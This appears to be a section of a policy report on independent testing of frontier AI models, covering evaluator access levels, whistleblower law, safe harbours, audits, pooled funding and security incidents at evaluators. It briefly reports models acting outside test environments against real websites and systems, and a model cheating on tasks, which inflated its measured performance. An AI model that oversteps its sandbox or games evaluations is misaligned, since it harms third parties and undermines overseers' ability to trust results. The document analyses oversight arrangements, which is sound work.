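Being free to report a problem is of little use to an evaluator who has not seen enough to find it. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time. It accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes" as appropriate, but does not define these in practical terms. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to define them in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They surveyed published evaluation reports, existing standards and research, talked to experts, and proposed three levels of access.

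| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable | Matching phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Can question the model and read its answers; minimal information about it | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Some view of the model's internal workings; substantial information | A significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Full access, including the ability to retrain the model; comprehensive information | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

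At the middle level, an evaluator might see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. These can make a measurement less noisy than counting answers alone. At the highest level, the evaluator can also see activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it runs, and can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its training has hidden.

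Even the lowest level, "black-box" access, can include the model's chain of thought and versions without safeguards, so much of the testing described in earlier sections would fall under it. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest periods in their scheme exceed 20 business days.

The researchers argue that better access reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, because evaluators can repeat tests and understand surprising results. Continued access to the same version would also let others check a result and would make it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

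Developers have reasonable objections. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and a dishonest one could use an unrestricted model for a cyberattack. Helping outsiders also takes time from staff busy with a launch. The paper recommends precautions familiar from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, supervised reading rooms and a staff member to look after the evaluator.

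It also lists NDAs among the safeguards. A tester with the deepest access would be the best witness to a concealed failure, but would probably have signed the strictest NDA. The three levels describe what an evaluator can see, so a developer could grant the highest level and still keep a veto over publication.

The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. If the AI Office adopted that interpretation, a developer could argue that the lowest level was "appropriate" for a model it considered a minor update. The developer's view of the risk would then influence how closely outsiders could check the model.

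### Bills before Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the gap in American law. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical wording as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill was still pending in August 2026.

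The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could tell a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a responsible manager about a violation of federal law on AI, or about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. No contract could waive these rights. The original bill already includes contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the defence amendment with extending protection to them.

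The law would therefore protect the biologist, who would not need to show that 50 people might die. If the developer blacklisted them for reporting to Congress, they could complain to the Labor Department and, after 180 days without a final decision, go to court.

However, the bill forbids retaliation by an "employer", meaning someone who pays the person for their work. Neither Labenz, who tested GPT-4, nor the artists who tested Sora were paid, so they would not clearly qualify. The phrase "any compensation" might cover the free use of models that OpenAI gives some assessors, but a court would have to decide.

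Staff at evaluation organisations would also have no claim against a developer that cut off their organisation's access because of something they reported. Advocates for AI whistleblowers point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) that these staff work for the organisation, not the developer. The advocates want the bill to cover anyone, paid or not, who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and to let organisations sue as well as people.

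Congress has had to fix this kind of gap before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud against shareholders. Gitau and colleagues report that officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors. An evaluator's employee who reported that a public company was deceiving its shareholders might be able to use that ruling, at least if their own employer punished them.

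The advocates also object to the phrase about a company's failure "to appropriately respond", which would require a whistleblower to prove both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate. If the developer had added even a poor filter, the biologist would have to show that it was not enough. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so the biologist would learn what it meant only from a court. Still, there is a case for giving companies a chance to fix a fault before officials get involved.

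Three broader proposals would affect testers less directly. As Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. A tester's warning could then reach an official with the power to stop a launch, a power California's attorney general does not clearly have. None of the three was law by 4 December, and the new government powers alone would not free a private tester from an NDA.

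Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and seem eager to investigate technology companies. Grassley's bill has supporters in both parties, so it may survive, but the new Congress could change who it covers.

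### Protection by type of outsider

Any individual tester can use the trade secret immunity and the SEC rule when they apply. Legal protection against retaliation by the developer depends much more on who the tester is.

| Outsider | California | New York's general law | EU Directive, for breaches of EU law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid independent red-teamer | None, unless a court treats them as an employee | Yes, including for dangers that break no law | Yes | Yes |
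| Employee of an outside evaluator | None against the developer | Probably only against their own employer | Yes, and their employer is protected too | Only against their own employer |
| Unpaid tester or artist | None | Probably none | Probably, as a volunteer | None, unless free access counts as pay |
| Employee of a business customer with early access | None against the developer | Probably only against their own employer | Unclear | Only against their own employer |

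## Proposals for testers who can publish, and the security case against

American law mainly protects testers who report a concern to an official, and does little for those who want to tell the public. Researchers have proposed remedies that developers could adopt without legislation. Some would protect testers from being sued or losing their accounts, while others would change who chooses testers, who pays them and what their reports must disclose. The main objection is that outsiders with access to powerful models are a security risk, and several incidents at evaluators in 2026 strengthened this objection.

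### Safe harbours

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm. They open an ordinary account and send hundreds of messages while posing as a distressed teenager. The developer's monitoring software may wrongly flag this as abuse. The developer can then close the account, and its terms of service may allow it to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend these testers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period,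 usually 90 days. The company could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

A company could defeat this arrangement by deciding for itself who was acting in good faith. In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved that right in their existing policies for security research. Longpre and colleagues instead wanted a standard of good faith that a researcher could defend in court.

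Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. In its terms, the company warned users whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues say that fear of such reactions leads some researchers to study milder problems or to share findings only with close contacts. Their evidence is informal, drawn from their own experience and conversations with colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people whom the risk deterred altogether.

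Criminals could also claim to be researchers. A legal safe harbour can deal with this afterwards, because anyone who used the model to hurt people would lose its protection for breaking the rules. It would not protect anyone from criminal charges. A technical safe harbour is harder to run, because the company has to tell researchers from criminals while both are typing the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities and non-profits vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, but admitted that companies might choose only a few partners and exclude their critics.

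After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI adopted part of it by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators of released models. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks that researchers face.

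A safe harbour of this kind covers released models and waives the terms of service, so it would not free an early-access tester from an NDA. It could help indirectly, because if more people can safely test a released model, one of them is more likely to find the fault that the early tester is not allowed to disclose. The developer would then gain less by hiding it.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

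Researchers also need to know whom to tell. In software security, the finder of a flaw usually reports it privately, the maker fixes it, and they agree on a date to publish. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that AI had no such routine. He had once tested software for a living, and that work had clear rules about whom to notify and when. When he found a flaw in an AI model, he wrote a paper and put it online. If other companies had built products on the model, it was unclear whether he should warn them too.

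Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes coordinated flaw disclosure, a remedy presented by Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face. It would add fuller documentation of models, automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes. Its scope would widen as people found new uses for AI.

The dispute process matters most when a developer wants to play down a failure. A software flaw either lets an intruder in or doesn't, but a company can always argue that a chatbot's bad advice was a reasonable answer to an odd question. The Bing users in India who complained about Sydney had nobody to appeal to when the help desk failed them.

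Developers have adopted this system for ordinary security flaws more than for problems with a model's behaviour. OpenAI's disclosure policy, for example, excludes jailbreaks. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that the law has a similar gap, and that legal protections for security researchers need to explicitly cover tests for bias and harmful answers.

### Audits with stated levels of assurance

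*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed something closer to a financial audit. An auditor would get confidential access to a company's models, records and staff, check its safety claims, and publish a conclusion that outsiders could rely on. The audit would cover the whole company, including models used only internally, so it could have established whether Anthropic's staff kept using the snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against deploying.

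The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much of an audit rests on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

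The two highest levels were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even a company that followed this advice could therefore deceive its auditor. METR could have been deceived in this way when it assumed that OpenAI's answers about how it had trained its models were true.

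Under the proposal, a company could correct factual errors in the draft but should have no undue influence on the conclusions. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, while the public might get a redacted version or a summary. OpenAI's board could have learned about GPT-4 from such a report in 2022, without Labenz having to approach a director privately. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their conclusions held, and the audit would expire when those conditions changed, so a company could not keep citing an audit of a model it had since retrained.

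Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice, so some companies may already have reached it without adopting anything new. Only parts of the rest of the proposal exist. California's laws of September 2026 on certifying evaluators and registering auditors resemble the accreditation scheme the proposal recommends. OpenAI's embedded assessors will see some of the internal records that an AAL-2 audit would need, but OpenAI chose the assessors and negotiated the terms.

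The proposal's many contributors included staff from METR and Apollo, and Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes auditing. They know the work well, but some of their employers could benefit if companies had to commission more of it.

### Audit cards

A less demanding reform would require evaluators to disclose the conditions they worked under. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed that a standard summary accompany each evaluation, either separately or as part of a system card. It would cover who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators could anonymise personal details and redact sensitive ones.

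Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed each kind of information, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources. On selection and payment, three reports gave minimal information and the other 17 gave none, for an average of 0.15. The 17 included reports by METR, Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute as well as by developers.

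These scores measured disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report that explained that nobody had reviewed it could still earn full marks for review. This rule is sensible if the scores are meant to help readers decide how far to trust a result.

METR has since begun to publish much of this information in its notes on independence, and Apollo can now do the same for its work at OpenAI. Neither necessarily got the idea from audit cards, and there is no clear sign that developers have adopted the standard format. An evaluator whose contract is confidential may also be unable to fill in a card. Epoch AI, for example, would have needed OpenAI's permission to name it on an audit card as FrontierMath's funder.

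### A pooled fund

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They pointed to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it.

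They suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, they put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate.

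Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum to bring the first members together and provide the initial money. That would be a practical way to start, but the forum's members are the companies the fund would assess, so the fund's independence would depend heavily on who appointed the people running it.

The fund does not appear to exist yet. In November, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still discussed how to collect and divide such money and how to select qualified evaluators.

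A fund that only paid the assessors would also leave the developer with its strongest form of control, which is deciding who gets access to its models. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it still needs their permission to test unreleased models. The fund would need the power to choose assessors itself, and the company would have to give them access.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such a change can make auditors more honest comes from industrial pollution audits in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator.

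Regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the results were unreliable. An auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client, and a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. This was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new rules. The other half went on hiring auditors as before.

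Under the new rules, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineers from an independent agency repeated a random sample of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being re-checked. In the second year, their pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

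The researchers ordered similar re-checks at some of the plants under the old rules, so they could compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' findings. Under those rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of these readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules reduced the rate of false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

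Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions.

### How far the experiment applies to AI

The new rules were introduced together, so Duflo and colleagues could not measure how much the random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses each contributed. They had some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses helped. A reformer who copied only the central payment might not get the same result.

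The old system also had safeguards much like those now proposed for AI. An auditing firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, auditors needed certificates, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Auditors falsified their readings anyway, which suggests that rotation and certification may not be enough for AI either.

Random assignment stopped the Gujarat plants from dropping auditors who reported bad news, a risk that AI evaluators also face. But Gujarat's auditors all did much the same job, whereas Apollo tests for scheming and SecureBio for biological risks, so neither could simply replace the other. With so few qualified organisations, a random draw might often have only one or two candidates.

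Re-checks would work for some AI tests. A second evaluator could count how often a model refused dangerous requests, much as the engineers re-measured smoke and waste water. A judgement that a model was scheming would be harder to re-check, because two careful evaluators might interpret the same behaviour differently. The developer would also have to keep the tested version available. Even so, a rule requiring someone to repeat a sample of the tests on the released model would have covered the final version of Claude Opus 4.

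Legal penalties also backed the experiment. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity, and the regulator could fine or close a plant that broke the pollution rules. The plants may have cleaned up only because they expected the regulator to act on the audits. Most AI developers give outsiders early access voluntarily, and could withdraw if they disliked the evaluator assigned to them.

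Finally, Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, which none of the evaluators discussed here has been shown to do. The concern with AI is more often that an evaluator omits, softens or cannot publish a finding. The experiment changed what auditors told a regulator, but it did not test whether they would tell the public or what would happen if the plants could veto their reports.

### Security incidents at evaluators

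Outside testers often need versions of a model without its usual safeguards. Anyone who stole that access, or carelessly connected the model to the internet, could cause harm that an ordinary customer could not.

In the July 2026 tests at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, models acted against real targets on the internet. The models had internet access by design at AISI and through a configuration error at Irregular. Irregular's fictional target happened to share a name with a real website. OpenAI said its model appeared to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise and had not used a sophisticated method to get out of the test environment. Irregular told OpenAI that the same environment had led to related incidents with other companies' models.

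On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen an API key in March, after a researcher put a personal server online with a fault in its login system. The key gave access only to public models. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of METR's free credits from a developer. METR did not notice at first, partly because its tests normally use a lot of computing and partly because the credits came with no bill or spending limit.

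In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models began probing METR's systems. Around the same time, an independent security researcher told METR about a separate flaw in a public website that exposed unpublished test data. The data was supposed to come only from public models, but included some sensitive material by mistake. METR believes the attackers never reached it.

| Incident | Who found it | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
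|---|---|---|---|
| Models act outside AISI's exercise | AISI, on 28 July 2026 | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August | 4 August, from AISI and OpenAI |
| Model breaks into a real website during Irregular's exercise | Irregular; date not given | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August, from OpenAI |
| Theft of METR's API key in March | METR; date not given | METR alerted the company after finding the theft; date not given | 31 August, from METR |
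| Exposure of METR's unpublished data in May | An independent researcher, who told METR | Not stated | 31 August, from METR |

These incidents are good reasons to control how outsiders use a model. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case and to monitor tests as they run. METR has hired a head of security, added spending alerts and separated its public websites from its internal systems. OpenAI promised to review how it approves risky tests and how quickly testers must report an incident.

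These incidents are much weaker reasons to control what outsiders publish. A right to approve METR's reports would not have protected METR's API key, and a confidentiality clause would not have disconnected Irregular's test from the internet. Keeping all testing in-house would not avoid the danger either, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own tests.

Security requirements can still affect independence, because they cost money. METR could pay for consultants and new staff, but a university group with three researchers might not be able to. If developers share models only with evaluators that can afford strong security, fewer evaluators will have access, and each developer will find it easier to avoid a critic. Safe harbours carry less of this risk, because they mostly concern public models with normal safeguards.

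Monitoring can also compromise a test. Charnock and colleagues recommend logging what evaluators do, so that a developer can spot anyone looking at systems outside the agreed review. But if the developer can read the evaluator's private questions, it could train the next model to answer them. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside testing, argues that developers and evaluators both need protection and that current methods neglect protection for evaluators.

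### When the tester is at fault

An evaluator also has reason to hide an incident caused by its own error. It could lose clients, donors or its access to models, and the owner of a damaged website might sue. Irregular and METR depend on a reputation for careful work, and AISI answers to a government.

All three told the developers concerned what had happened, and AISI and METR published their own mistakes in some detail. METR admitted in a footnote that it had taken the faulty part of its website offline and then put it back a few days later without noticing the flaw. Irregular promised a white paper. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, it referred to "emerging categories of security incidents". That phrase overstates how new the incident was, since OpenAI attributed it to a misconfigured test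 and a basic weakness in a website.

METR published its account of the stolen key about five months after the theft. It had to investigate first, and publishing too early could have helped the attackers, but the delay also shows how long an evaluator and a developer can keep an incident to themselves. METR did not name the company that had supplied the credits. It showed the post to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response.

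In such a case, the evaluator and the developer may both prefer silence, because the evaluator wants to protect its reputation and the developer would rather not explain why it trusted that evaluator with its model. Giving testers more freedom to publish would not help if they did not want to publish.

Someone therefore has to check the testers. AISI asked METR to review its July incident independently, and METR disclosed its own security failures a few weeks later. Those failures do not disqualify METR, and it may have learned a good deal from them. But a small group of organisations that review each other could become reluctant to criticise. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They modelled it on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

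### What developers' guidance leaves out

Developers have published their own advice on outside testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is mostly about making results accurate. In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports, exactly which system they tested, how much computing power they used, and how they checked for problems such as cheating, memorised answers and models recognising that they are being tested.

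Much of this is good advice. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR stopped counting tasks on which the model had cheated. It also cites a hacking test by AISI, in which models did up to 59% better when they could use ten times as much text to work through a problem. The models were still improving when they reached the text limit, so their scores were only a lower bound on what they could do.

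OpenAI calls avoidable underestimates of this kind a failure of measurement. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives an evaluator only three days risks causing such a failure. The playbook asks evaluators to report the time and computing power a test used. It does not ask for the number of days the developer allowed, the fee the developer paid or the developer's rights over the text.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's members use outside testers. Developers decide when outside testing is useful and how deep it should go, give testers only the information they need, and expect them to keep confidentiality agreements. The forum also says that effective assessments need independent judgement and that the field needs a sustainable way to pay for them. The forum presents all this as current practice, not as a standard, and excludes broader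 auditing from the report.

The developer therefore usually decides whether a test takes place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's safety policy 25% on having outsiders repeat its evaluations, because the company promised to work with outside testers only if it judged this necessary.

| Question | Developers' guidance | Independent researchers' proposals |
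|---|---|---|
| How much should testers see? | The minimum necessary (Frontier Model Forum) | Models, records and staff, under secure conditions (Brundage and colleagues) |
| Who decides the depth of a test? | The developer (Frontier Model Forum) | Both sides agree on access before the review starts, so the developer cannot restrict it after a worrying finding (Charnock and colleagues) |
| What should a report disclose? | The claim, the system, the methods and the computing used (OpenAI) | Also how the developer chose and paid the testers (Staufer and colleagues) |
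| Who approves publication? | Not addressed | The developer may correct facts, but should not influence conclusions (Brundage and colleagues) |

Both sides still agree that evaluators should keep weapons-related details and working attacks secret, and that developers should be able to point out mistakes. In a discussion summarised by UK AISI, government evaluators said that what to share was an open question, though they expected less difficulty with tests of harmless abilities.

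The sharpest disagreement is over who approves publication. In their guidance, OpenAI and the forum both praise independent judgement but do not say whether a developer may suppress the result. In practice, this depends on the contract, and under OpenAI's published supplier terms the tester needs written approval to publish. OpenAI's list of what it would review after the July incidents did not include publication.

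Under Apollo's new agreement, OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, which shows that a compromise is possible. But the two could still disagree over a passage that OpenAI says would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker, and that Apollo thinks would only embarrass the company. Coordinated flaw disclosure includes someone to settle such a dispute. Neither OpenAI's playbook nor the forum's report provides for one, so a tester who disagreed would have to give way, break the contract or go to court.
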